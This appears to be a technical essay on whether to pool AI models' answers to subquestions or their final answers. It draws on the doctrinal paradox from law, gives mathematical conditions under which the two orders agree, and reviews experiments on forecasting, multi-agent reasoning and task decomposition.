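# Pooling subanswers or final answers when several AI systems work on one decomposed task

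## The question and a small example

Several AI models can work on one question by splitting it into parts and each answering every part. The designer can then combine their answers in two ways. One is to combine the models' answers to each part and work out a final answer from the results. The other is to have each model work out its own final answer and then combine those. The two methods can give opposite results from the same answers to the parts. Lawyers noticed this problem in courts long before it came up in AI systems, and most of the theory comes from law, philosophy and economics. Few experiments on AI systems compare the two methods directly.

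Suppose three models check the claim that a trial supports a new treatment. The claim holds only if the researchers randomised the patients properly (A) and the effect was large enough to matter (B). The models answer as follows.

| | A | B | Claim (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three models accept A and two accept B, so a majority vote on each part accepts both, and the answer to the claim is yes. But two of the three models reject the claim, so a majority vote on the final answers gives no. The results differ even though each model is consistent, because the majority for A (models 1 and 2) and the majority for B (models 1 and 3) overlap only in model 1, the only model that accepts both parts.

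A model that reasons consistently can hold four sets of views here: yes to both parts, yes to A only, yes to B only, or no to both. Three models can therefore answer in 64 ways. In six of these, each model gives a different one of the three patterns in the table above, which produces the conflict. If all 64 are equally likely, the conflict occurs about 9% of the time, the figure that the political theorist Christian List gives in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002). This probability rises towards 25% as the group grows. Real models do not answer at random, and the probability is sensitive to how likely each set of views is. When each of the three patterns in the table has a probability of about a third, List finds a conflict in roughly 22% of three-member groups.

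### The terms

Each part of a task, such as A, is a *subquestion*, and one model's answer to it is a *subanswer*. The table holds six subanswers. A *participant* is whoever answers subquestions, whether a model, a sampled copy of a model or a human overseer.

The *assembly rule* turns a set of subanswers into a final answer. Here the final answer is yes only if every part is yes, but if the subanswers were probabilities, the rule might be to multiply them. The *pooling rule* turns several participants' answers to the same question into one. Here it is a majority vote, though it could be a mean or a median. In the table, *pool-first* means applying the pooling rule down columns A and B, then the assembly rule along the bottom row. *Assemble-first* means applying the assembly rule along each model's row, then the pooling rule down the last column. Both methods produce the answer in the bottom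 right-hand corner, and in this example their answers differ.

All three models answered the same two subquestions, which makes the list a *shared decomposition*. Pool-first needs one because it combines several participants' answers to the same subquestion. Assemble-first does not need one. If model 3 had tested the claim with two other subquestions, C and D, its final answer would still count as one vote among three.

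Errors can also be correlated in two ways. *Between-model correlation* is the tendency of different participants to make the same error on the same subquestion, as when models 1 and 2 both accept A because both learned it from the same mistaken source. *Within-model correlation* is the tendency of one participant's answers to different subquestions to be wrong together, or to be high or low together. For example, model 1 answered yes twice and may answer yes to most questions. That would matter a good deal here because model 1 is the only model in both majorities.

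### Three choices that are easy to confuse

A designer has to decide how to split the task, how to pool, and when to pool. Pool-first and assemble-first differ only in when they pool, but the other two decisions affect the result at least as much. If a comparison changes two of these decisions at once, readers cannot tell which one made the difference.

The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes schemes in which human designers write the full list of subtasks from those in which a language model helps to produce it. A fixed list saves the model from planning, lowers the variance of the results and lets the designer add checks for known weaknesses, but it fits some inputs badly because nobody can adapt it to each case. The choice also affects the ordering question. A human-written list is automatically shared, while models that each plan their own work may produce lists that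 do not match, which makes pool-first impossible until someone aligns them.

Majority voting is only one way to pool answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares voting, including votes weighted by each model's confidence, with deliberation, both with and without a requirement to reach consensus. The finding in its title is in tension with *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), in which three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave better collective judgments after talking to each other than aggregation alone produced. The gain held for numerical estimates, expert evaluation, spotting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger agent, and forecasting, but only when the models came from different families. Both results concern how to pool answers, and neither settles whether a group should deliberate over each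 subquestion or over the final answer.

*Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) treats pool-first and assemble-first as the two ends of a continuum. Its method picks the consistent set of answers closest to the group's average, and a single number sets how heavily votes on the final claim weigh against votes on the parts. At zero weight the method is pool-first, and as the weight grows without limit it becomes assemble-first. For the three models above, it gives yes if a vote on the claim weighs less than a vote on a part, and no if it weighs the same or more.

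### Where AI systems meet the problem

The closest current match to the example is a panel of models that checks a claim. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) studies panels of language models that propose, challenge and concede before the system returns a verdict and a confidence level. Unanimous panels in its data were wrong 18% of the time, so agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. The ordering question arises when such a panel breaks the claim into parts, because the system can then pool the models' answers on each part or their final verdicts.

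The same question arises in other settings. Several models may each answer the parts of a research question, and someone must combine their answers into one report. Forecasters may estimate the probability of each step in an argument that needs every step to hold. AI judges may score an essay or a piece of code against a list of criteria, and the designer can either average the judges' scores on each criterion and then compute a total, or have each judge compute a total and then combine the totals.

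Splitting up work matters most in human oversight of AI. Factored cognition means solving a task by breaking it into small subquestions that people or models answer separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) lists such splitting among the core strategies for overseeing AI and cites the recursive summarising of whole books as an early success.

When the work is too large for any one overseer, assemble-first may be impossible. An overseer who has read three chapters of a forty-chapter report has no final answer to contribute. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a scheme with the same limitation, in which models keep the subtasks they are confident about and pass the rest to humans, so no single participant fills a complete row of the table. A designer can choose between the two orders only if each participant can cover the whole task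 or can be given the resources to do so. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that not every task divides cleanly and that subtasks can lose context or arrive under-specified. These problems affect both orders.

### From courtrooms to a general theory

The three-model table adapts a courtroom example, with models in place of judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern discussion to the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who pointed out in 1986 that a court with several judges can reach a paradoxical result when it combines opinions on connected issues. It also lists the mathematician Poisson (1837) and the Italian legal theorist Vacca (1921) as forerunners. In the standard version, three judges hear a contract case in which the defendant is liable only if the contract forbade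 a certain action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each point has a two-to-one majority, so voting issue by issue makes the defendant liable, even though two of the three judges would vote against liability on the case as a whole.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004) write in *The Many as One* that the method of voting makes no difference to the outcome in most cases. But the awkward pattern can arise in any group of three or more whose decision depends on at least two smaller ones, not only in courts, where it is convenient to observe.

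According to List's *Judgment aggregation* (2012), the name "doctrinal paradox" dates from a 1992 article by Kornhauser. The philosopher Philip Pettit then extended the problem beyond law in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). He imagined workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, and who agree to do so only if the danger is serious and the equipment works. Pettit preferred "discursive" because the problem can arise without legal doctrine, in any group that judges on the basis of reasons. He preferred "dilemma" because nothing about the problem is strictly paradoxical, and the group has two options that each have a drawback. Following the majority on each part can commit the group to a conclusion that most members reject, while voting directly on the conclusion can produce a verdict that contradicts what most members think about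 the parts.

Economists and logicians took up the problem at about this point. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes how List and Pettit turned the dilemma into an impossibility theorem, the first of many. Roughly, the theorem rules out any method that accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally, decides every proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone, and always returns a complete and consistent result. So even a cleverer pooling rule must give up at least one of these properties. Of the two orders, pool-first ignores the votes on the claim itself, while assemble-first leaves the group without a collective view on A or B.

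In this literature, pool-first is called the "premise-based procedure" and assemble-first the "conclusion-based procedure". The match is close, except that the theory normally assumes each judge's verdict follows from that judge's own findings. A language model may accept A, accept B and still reject the claim. It then matters whether the designer applies the assembly rule to the model's subanswers or asks the model for its conclusion.

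### What "better" can mean

Neither order is correct by definition. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, held that neither way of voting is always better and that judges should choose between them openly, by a "metavote", when a paradoxical case comes up. They wanted the judges to consider, among other things, whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. The designer of an AI system must make a similar choice, usually before seeing any answers.

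The obvious standard is a correct final answer. This standard applies only when a correct answer exists, as it does for the claim about the trial but not for every group choice. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends picking a restaurant, where it is sensible to count how many want each restaurant and ignore their reasons.

A stricter standard also requires correct reasons. Suppose A is true and B is false, so the claim is false. Assemble-first gets this right, with two votes for no. Model 2 reached its no by judging both parts correctly. Model 3 rejected the true part and accepted the false one, and its two mistakes happened to produce the right conclusion. If A and B are both true, pool-first gets the claim and both parts right, while assemble-first gets the claim wrong. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, found that pool-first always does better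 on the stricter standard and usually, though not always, on the looser one, assuming that voters err independently of one another. Sampled copies of a single AI model are unlikely to meet that condition. The stricter standard is worth applying when somebody will reuse the subanswers, for instance if next month's review relies on the finding about A.

In the example, both orders take about the same amount of work, because they use the same six subanswers and combining them takes almost no effort. Pool-first can need fewer subanswers when overseers don't have to answer every subquestion. With ten subquestions and five overseers, assemble-first takes fifty subanswers, while pool-first with three overseers on each subquestion takes thirty and lets each overseer stay with familiar material.

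Pool-first also makes the result easier to check. *Democracy and Argument*, an earlier draft of Bovens and Rabinowicz's work, points out that voting on the premises makes them public, so people who dislike the conclusion can attack them. Pool-first similarly gives a reviewer one short list, "A holds, B holds, so the claim holds", and a reviewer who doubts B knows where to look. After assemble-first, the reviewer has a "no" and two models that disagree about the reason for it.

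## Checking whether the order can change the result

A designer can often tell whether the order matters by examining the pooling and assembly rules before any model has answered. The order is irrelevant exactly when assembling the pooled subanswers gives the same result as pooling the assembled answers, for every table of subanswers the participants could produce. One table where the results differ is enough to show that the order can matter, but a table where they agree doesn't rule out a difference on another.

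Mathematicians say that two rules *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result, and *Aggregation operators and commuting* uses the same term. The test applies only if the designer computes each participant's final answer with the assembly rule, instead of asking the participant for its own conclusion.

### Pairs that always agree

If the final answer is a weighted sum of the subanswers with fixed weights, averaging the subanswers first gives the same result as averaging the final answers. Suppose several AI judges score an essay for argument and style, and each judge's total is 0.7 times the argument score plus 0.3 times the style score. The average of the totals equals 0.7 times the average argument score plus 0.3 times the average style score, because both calculations add the same terms in a different order. If each judge chooses its own weights, this equality is no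 longer guaranteed, because each total then multiplies weights and scores that both vary between judges.

Adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events is also a weighted sum, with every weight equal to one, so taking the mean before or after the addition gives the same result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the order does change the result when the mean is combined with updating on new evidence by Bayes' rule. With a rescaled geometric mean, the order matters for addition but not for updating. No pooling formula gives the same result in either order for both steps, so none is safe with every assembly rule.

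If the final answer is the product of the subanswers, pooling with the geometric mean gives the same result in either order. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and the root of a product equals the product of the roots. Suppose two models estimate how many homes in a city have a piano. One estimates 100,000 households and an ownership rate of 10%, and the other estimates 400,000 and 40%. Their final answers are 10,000 and 160,000, which have a geometric mean of 40,000. Pooling the subanswers first gives 200,000 households and a rate of 20%, and their product is again 40,000. With ordinary means, pooling the final answers gives 85,000, but pooling the subanswers first gives 62,500.

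A pair that passes the check can still be inaccurate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) pooled rough estimates from teams of up to thirty copies of one model by taking their geometric mean. For the median model, a team of thirty had only 1.7% less error than a single copy, because the copies mostly missed in the same direction on the same question. The copies estimated whole quantities, so the experiment did not compare the two orders.

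The order cannot change the result if answers are pooled by unanimity and the task requires all parts to hold. In either order, the result is yes only if every entry in the table is yes. The order also makes no difference if the pooling rule accepts whatever any single participant accepts and the task requires at least one part to hold, because one yes anywhere in the table is enough in either order.

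A theorem by János Aczél can help find other numerical pairs of assembly and pooling rules. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, states it for the case where the same averaging rule runs along the rows and down the columns. If that rule is continuous, treats all inputs alike, rises whenever any input rises and returns x when every input is x, the two orders always agree only if the rule is a *quasi-arithmetic* mean. Such a mean converts each number to another scale, takes the ordinary average there and converts the result back. A designer can therefore look for a scale on which the assembly rule adds and the pooling rule averages. On a logarithmic scale, for example, a product becomes a sum and a geometric mean becomes an ordinary average, so these two rules give the same result in either order.

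### Pairs that can disagree

With "all parts must hold", the order can change the result of majority voting, as it did when three models checked the medical trial. A cleverer voting rule does not help much. In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) start from the known result that order never matters only for voting rules that ignore the votes or require unanimity within some fixed subgroup, which may be a single participant. They then prove that if order doesn't matter for nearly all tables of votes, the rule must behave almost exactly like one of these, however many participants vote. Their theorem assumes votes drawn at random with equal probabilities, but models that mostly agree will produce fewer conflicts.

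Even under unanimity, the order can change the result when a claim holds if at least one of its parts holds. If one model accepts only A and another accepts only B, the claim passes when their final answers are pooled, because both models accept it. It fails when their subanswers are pooled first, because neither part has unanimous support. *Sugeno Integrals and the Commutation Problem* describes a broader version of this problem, which Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier found. Certain pessimistic rules commute with each other, and so do their optimistic counterparts, but a pessimistic rule across participants does not commute with an optimistic one across criteria.

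With the median, the order can change the result under nearly any assembly rule, even simple addition. Suppose three judges score an answer (1, 5), (2, 2) and (6, 1) on two criteria. Taking the median on each criterion first gives 2 and 2, for a total of 4. Adding each judge's scores first gives totals of 6, 4 and 7, with a median of 6. The results differ because the judges' scores rank differently on the two criteria. If the judges rank the same way on every criterion, one judge supplies every median, and both methods give the same result for any assembly rule that rises with its inputs.

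Designers like the median because one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot move it far. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models as legal advisers, uses it for this reason. Its AI judges make yes-or-no decisions about many small points, and a judge's score is the share of points that the advice satisfies. The benchmark takes the median of three such scores, which is assemble-first. Pool-first would take a majority vote on each point and then compute the share. If each judge accepts a different one of three points, assemble-first gives one third and pool-first gives zero. When a conflict of interest leaves only two judges, the benchmark takes the mean of their scores, and averaging on each point first would give the same result.

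Rescaling pooled probabilities can make the order affect the result when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for A, and each gives the same probability for B as for A. If we pool with geometric means and assemble by multiplying, both orders give 0.127. But people who pool with geometric means usually rescale the results so that the probabilities of yes and no add up to one. With rescaling, pooling first gives 0.25 and assembling first gives 0.20.

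The effect can be much larger when language models write text. A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each successive token (a word or piece of a word). In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 one prompt about a favourite physicist and another about a favourite author, and looked for completions that suited both. They multiplied the two prompts' probabilities token by token, rescaling each time, and separately multiplied the probabilities of whole completions. As a check, they scored the same 200 completions with a prompt that asked for a physicist and author together. The whole-completion scores correlated with this check at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at only 0.090. Rescaling at each token gave higher scores to bland completions such as "a great guy" than to "Carl Sagan". This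 experiment compares the two orders directly, though on an old model and with tokens in place of subquestions.

The order can also change the result when inconsistent answers are repaired before or after pooling. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) gives an example in which one expert assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flu pandemic in a certain year and 0.1 to no pandemic, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.6. Neither pair adds up to one. Averaging the experts' numbers and then scaling the averages so that they sum to one gives a pandemic probability of 0.50. Scaling each expert's numbers first and then averaging gives 0.54. If the repair instead adds the same amount to both numbers in a pair so that they sum to one, the result is 0.50 in either order.

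Mismatched rules can even overturn a unanimous preference. In *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Forman and Peniwati (1996) study a method that ranks options by comparing them in pairs on each criterion. In their example, three people compare two options on three equally important criteria. On each of the first two criteria, two people prefer option 2 by two to one and the other prefers option 1 by 99 to one, with a different person dissenting each time. On the last criterion, everyone prefers option 2 by nine to one. The geometric mean favours option 1 by about 2.9 to one on each of the first two criteria. Averaging the pooled results across all three criteria then puts option 1 ahead with about 53% of the score, although each person's own scores put option 2 ahead. The reversal occurs because the method pools with a geometric mean and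 assembles with an ordinary one. Forman and Peniwati do not regard this as an error if the group is acting as a single unit. Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024) note in *My part is bigger than yours* that the two orders become equivalent when geometric means also turn the comparisons into a ranking.

### The size of the gap

The mean fails with a product, and for two factors the gap has a simple formula. Suppose participant i gives probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ, and the averages across participants are ā and b̄. Write aᵢ = ā + dᵢ and bᵢ = b̄ + eᵢ, so that dᵢ and eᵢ are the participant's distances from the two averages. Multiplying these and averaging over participants gives

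mean of aᵢbᵢ = āb̄ + ā × (mean of eᵢ) + b̄ × (mean of dᵢ) + mean of dᵢeᵢ

Distances from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish. The left side is the assemble-first result and āb̄ is the pool-first result, which leaves

assemble-first − pool-first = mean of dᵢeᵢ

The right side is the *covariance* of the two subanswers across participants. It is positive when participants who give a high answer to one subquestion tend to give a high answer to the other, and negative when they tend to give a low one. The table below shows the calculation for three participants, first with matching subanswers and then with the second column reversed.

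| | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Participant 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Participant 3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Assemble-first | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| Pool-first | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Gap (covariance) | +0.107 | −0.107 |

Pool-first gives 0.25 both times because it uses only the column averages, and reversing a column does not change its average.

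The gap is never larger than the product of the two columns' standard deviations, so it is small whenever the participants nearly agree on either subquestion. For probabilities it cannot exceed 0.25, a limit it reaches when half the participants are certain that both parts are true and the other half are certain that both are false. For rare events, a tiny gap can still be large relative to the answers. If two participants give (0.01, 0.01) and (0.03, 0.03), assemble-first gives 0.0005, which is 25% more than the 0.0004 from pool-first.

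The gap between the two results measures within-model correlation, but it doesn't show which result is right. The matching answers in the table could come from three equally informed models, one that gives high numbers to everything and another that gives low ones. If the parts are independent and each has a true probability of 0.5, pool-first is exactly right. But participant 1 might instead have read a reliable report that supports both parts. The true final probability could then be close to 0.81, and assemble-first would be nearer than pool-first, though still far off.

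AI judges show within-model correlation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how closely each judge's scores for different traits of an essay moved together after a statistical adjustment for differences in writing ability. The correlation averaged 0.26 across twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. These figures depend heavily on the adjustment. For the same human raters, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.26 under one version and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Even with strong correlation, the two orders give the same result if the judges' scores go into a fixed weighted total and the designer takes the mean.

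Some researchers don't consider a gap between the two results a fault. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports objections from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled probability is not any one person's belief and so need not behave like one. A designer who has to report a single number must still choose between the two results.

### More factors, other rules and pass marks

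With three or more factors, the gap depends on more than one covariance. For three, it is the sum of the three pairwise covariances, each multiplied by the average of the remaining factor, plus the average product of the three factors' deviations from their averages. If each participant in the matching example gives a third subquestion the same number it gave the first two, assemble-first gives 0.285 and pool-first gives 0.125. With ten such subquestions, assemble-first gives 0.117 and pool-first gives 0.001.

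Checking pairs of columns is therefore not enough. Suppose four participants give (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pairwise covariance is zero, but assemble-first gives 0.25 and pool-first gives 0.125.

When at least one of two independent parts must hold, the probability is a + b − ab and the gap changes sign. Averaging a + b gives the same result in either order, so the gap comes only from ab, which is now subtracted. For the matching answers, assemble-first gives 0.643 and pool-first gives 0.75. With majority voting on yes-or-no answers, if all parts must hold and the two orders disagree, pool-first always gives yes and assemble-first gives no, because a majority that accepts the whole claim also accepts every part. If at least one part must hold, any disagreement goes the other way.

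Adding a pass mark can make the order matter even for a pair of rules that passed the check without one. Suppose three judges' totals are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, and the pass mark is 0.5. The mean total is 0.6, which is a pass. If each judge applies the mark and the majority decides, the result is a fail by two to one. Using the median instead of the mean avoids this disagreement when the number of judges is odd, because the median then reaches the mark exactly when a majority of the totals do. The pass mark also determines whether a gap between two results changes the decision. With a mark of 0.3, 0.357 passes and 0.25 fails, but with a mark of 0.5 both fail.

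### Applying the test

The designer should first write down both rules in full, including any weights, rescaling, repairs and pass marks, and then look for a passing pair.

| Assembly rule | Pooling rule that passes | Common rules that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Mean | Median |
| Product | Geometric mean without rescaling | Mean, median |
| All parts must hold (yes or no) | Unanimity | Majority |
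| At least one part must hold (yes or no) | One yes is enough | Majority, unanimity |
| At least one part must hold (independent probabilities) | Geometric mean of the probabilities that each part fails | Mean, median |

If the pair passes, the designer can choose an order on other grounds, such as cost or ease of checking. If it fails, the designer should compute both results from the same recorded subanswers. Small differences that never move a result across a pass mark may not be worth pursuing. For larger ones, the designer needs questions with known answers and a statistical comparison to find out which order is more accurate. Switching to a rule that passes just to remove the disagreement is risky. Unanimity, for example, lets a single mistaken model block a true claim.

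## Checking whether the subquestions hold all the relevant evidence

Even when both orders give the same result, that result can be wrong because the list of subquestions is incomplete. Suppose five models check the earlier claim about a medical trial, and all five answer yes to the subquestions on randomisation (A) and the size of the reported effect (B). But three of them also notice that a third of the treated patients dropped out and that the researchers excluded them from the results. If the treatment failed those patients, the true effect could be far smaller than reported. These three models have good reason to doubt the claim even though they answered yes to both subquestions.

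Pool-first gives a unanimous yes to A and B, so the final answer is yes regardless of the dropouts. Assemble-first does no better if the designer computes each model's final answer from its answers to A and B. It helps only if each model can choose how to split the claim or state its own conclusion. The three doubtful models can then add a subquestion about dropouts (C), answer it unfavourably and reject the claim, so the claim loses by three votes to two.

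If only one model had detected the dropouts, the other four would have outvoted it. Adding C to the shared list works better in that case, because every model then has to check for dropouts, and some that missed them may find them. A designer can get both benefits by asking each model for its own list, merging the lists and having every model answer the merged list. This takes an extra round, and it fails if the models are copies of each other and all miss the same thing.

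Assemble-first can also lose evidence when participants hold different pieces of it. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example that amounts to tossing three coins and asking whether the number of heads is odd. If three participants each see a different coin, each final answer is a guess, because one coin gives no information about whether the total is odd. Pooling the three guesses produces another guess, whereas collecting the three subanswers first gives the right answer every time.

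### Premises, evidence and checks

The damage from a missing subquestion depends on how the designer uses the subanswers. If they are *premises*, a fixed rule turns them into the final answer, so evidence that no subquestion covers has no effect. If they are *evidence*, a model reads them alongside the original question and makes an overall judgment, so it can allow for the dropouts even though no subanswer mentions them. Subanswers can also serve as a *check*, where a participant answers the whole question directly and the designer compares that answer with the one assembled from the subanswers.

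When subanswers are evidence, the designer still has to choose whether one model judges from everybody's pooled subanswers or each participant judges from its own and the designer pools the judgments. But without a fixed rule for combining subanswers into a final answer, the designer can't check in advance whether it matters if pooling comes before or after judging.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) draws the distinction between premises and evidence for AI judges that score a model's answers during training. In "explicit aggregation", the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted marks. In "implicit aggregation", the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall score. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the two in training a medical model. After 200 steps, explicit aggregation scored 56.2 on a set of hard medical conversations, and implicit aggregation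 scored 50.5. When the scores were adjusted for length, explicit aggregation fell behind, at 3.8 to 31.9, because its answers had grown to about twice the length. The report suggests that the formula kept rewarding every further criterion an answer met, while the overall score eventually stopped rising as answers made more points. Plausibly, the criteria did too little to discourage padding, and judging the whole answer partly made up for that.

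### A forecasting experiment

The most relevant forecasting experiment uses subanswers as evidence. It measures accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

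Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran the experiment at the forecasting company FutureSearch. They drew 500 questions at random from a set of 1,499 about events in late 2025, and an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions without seeing the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question with the subforecasts and their research in its context. Its instructions were to use the subforecasts if they helped but not to anchor on them too much. For comparison, it also forecast the same questions without this material.

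The Brier score was 0.132 with subquestions and 0.141 without. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 0.115 to 0.149 and 0.122 to 0.161. But because both sets of forecasts cover the same questions, resampling the questions many times and counting how often each method wins is more informative. Forecasts with subquestions won in 94.4% of 10,000 bootstrap samples. That is decent evidence of an improvement. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, although 94.4% falls just short of the usual 95% threshold.

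It is less clear that splitting the question caused the improvement. GPT-5 researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, so it may have found newer information. The forecasts with subquestions also drew on more research in total, and the experiment did not test putting the same extra effort into the undivided question.

Bosse and colleagues also split the scores into two components, and the results suggest that the subquestions didn't supply missing facts. Calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often events happened, fell from 0.026 to 0.008. But the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, dropping from 0.091 to 0.083 on a measure where higher is better. New facts would normally improve that measure, so the subforecasts may instead have helped by correcting over- or underconfidence.

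The experiment tests decomposition. It doesn't test the order of pooling, because each subquestion had only one forecast and each main question had only one final forecaster.

### Equal budgets

Splitting a task usually means using more computation on it, so a fair test has to hold computation constant. Tran and Kiela did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026). They tested four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts, and gave every design the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning.

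In two of the designs, a planner split the question, workers solved the parts either one after another or in parallel, and another model call combined the results. In the other multi-agent designs, every worker received the whole question. The workers took different roles, debated, or answered independently and had a judge pick the best answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

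| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| Split, in sequence | 0.364 | 0.379 | 0.387 |
| Split, in parallel | 0.322 | 0.369 | 0.399 |
| Whole question, different roles | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.423 |
| Whole question, debate | 0.370 | 0.388 | 0.420 |
| Whole question, judge picks | 0.280 | 0.333 | 0.420 |

At 100 tokens, no design had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. At 10,000 tokens, the designs that showed every worker the whole question had almost caught up, while the two that split it were still about three to four points behind. This suggests that more thinking makes up for dividing the budget among workers but not for dividing the question. The result is only indirect evidence about the order of pooling, because no two workers answered the same subquestion.

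The systems had equal token limits but used different amounts. On one set of questions, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, one of the models, Qwen3, averaged about 1,300 thinking tokens as a single agent and about 5,600 when a judge picked among several answers, with the same accuracy.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's lead with a result from information theory. A message written from some material cannot contain more information about the answer than the material itself, so a perfect reader would always do at least as well with the full material. Some of the failures they report fit this account. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but wrongly when working in sequence. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the sequential reasoning but not in the final answer.

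Real models make imperfect use of their context, and the single agent can lose its lead when it uses its context poorly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the models' reasoning before the final answer. The sequential design did better than the single agent when they masked or replaced 70% of the reasoning, but the single agent kept a small lead when they deleted the same share.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, including this one, and found a similar pattern. On average, multi-agent systems scored about four points below baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Many of those systems used debate instead of splitting the task, so the figure doesn't measure how much splitting a task hurts performance.

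### When splitting hurts

Splitting a question can fail even when the list of subquestions is good. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked every decomposition by hand, so that correct answers to all the parts would guarantee a correct final answer, and then tested nine models on 1,433 questions. Weaker models often improved a great deal. On one set of questions, Llama 70B rose from 45.5% correct to 72.3% when it received the full list of subquestions.

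The strongest models gained little from the list of steps, and their scores depended on how they received it. On the hardest set, GPT-5.1 scored 53.9% when it answered directly and 54.3% when it saw the question and all the steps together. It scored 46.1% when it answered each step separately without seeing the original question. A designer who uses a shared decomposition should usually show participants the main question, unless there is a specific reason to hide it.

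Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, separated the effect of splitting a task from the effect of passing on only a summary. They kept the same subtasks and compared workers that received short messages with a single agent that saw all the earlier work. Short messages helped all three models in a simulated household, where the next worker mainly needed to know where an object was. In office tasks that depended on exact identifiers and timestamps, short messages hurt all three. In trip planning, the strongest model's pass rate on constraints that involve the whole itinerary fell by 23 points. A task is therefore suitable for splitting when a short subanswer can include everything that later steps need from it.

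Giving an agent a fixed list of subtasks can lower its performance even when it can see all the information. Yu and colleagues also tested a single agent that received the planner's subtasks and kept everything in view. The strongest model's success rate fell from 90% to 71% in the household task, although it rose by about two points in an online shopping task. A shared decomposition may similarly lower the performance of any participant that would have approached the problem differently. Letting each participant decompose the problem itself avoids this, but makes the resulting chains of reasoning harder to merge.

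Splitting a task can improve or worsen results, depending on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent, matching computing effort. On financial analysis that divided cleanly, the best team design scored 81% higher than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every team design scored 39% to 70% lower.

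Keeping everything together can also reduce accuracy. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined several tasks in one prompt, using tasks that models had solved in all three separate attempts. Accuracy fell on nearly every set of tasks, and running out of context did not explain the drop. A participant that answers twenty subquestions at once may therefore do worse than one that answers them separately, even if both can see the main question.

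### Signs of an inadequate list

A designer can look for missing subquestions by asking each participant for a direct answer to the main question as well as its subanswers. If the direct answer keeps differing from the one assembled from the subanswers, the list of subquestions may be missing something. It is best to ask for the direct answer in a separate call, so that the list doesn't influence it.

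Some differences between a model's direct answer and the answer calculated from its subanswers are just noise. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, such as a factory closing, and separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as the probability that a news source was careful and the probability of closure if it was. He asked some questions in three wordings to see which gaps persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly depended on the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than two percentage points on average.

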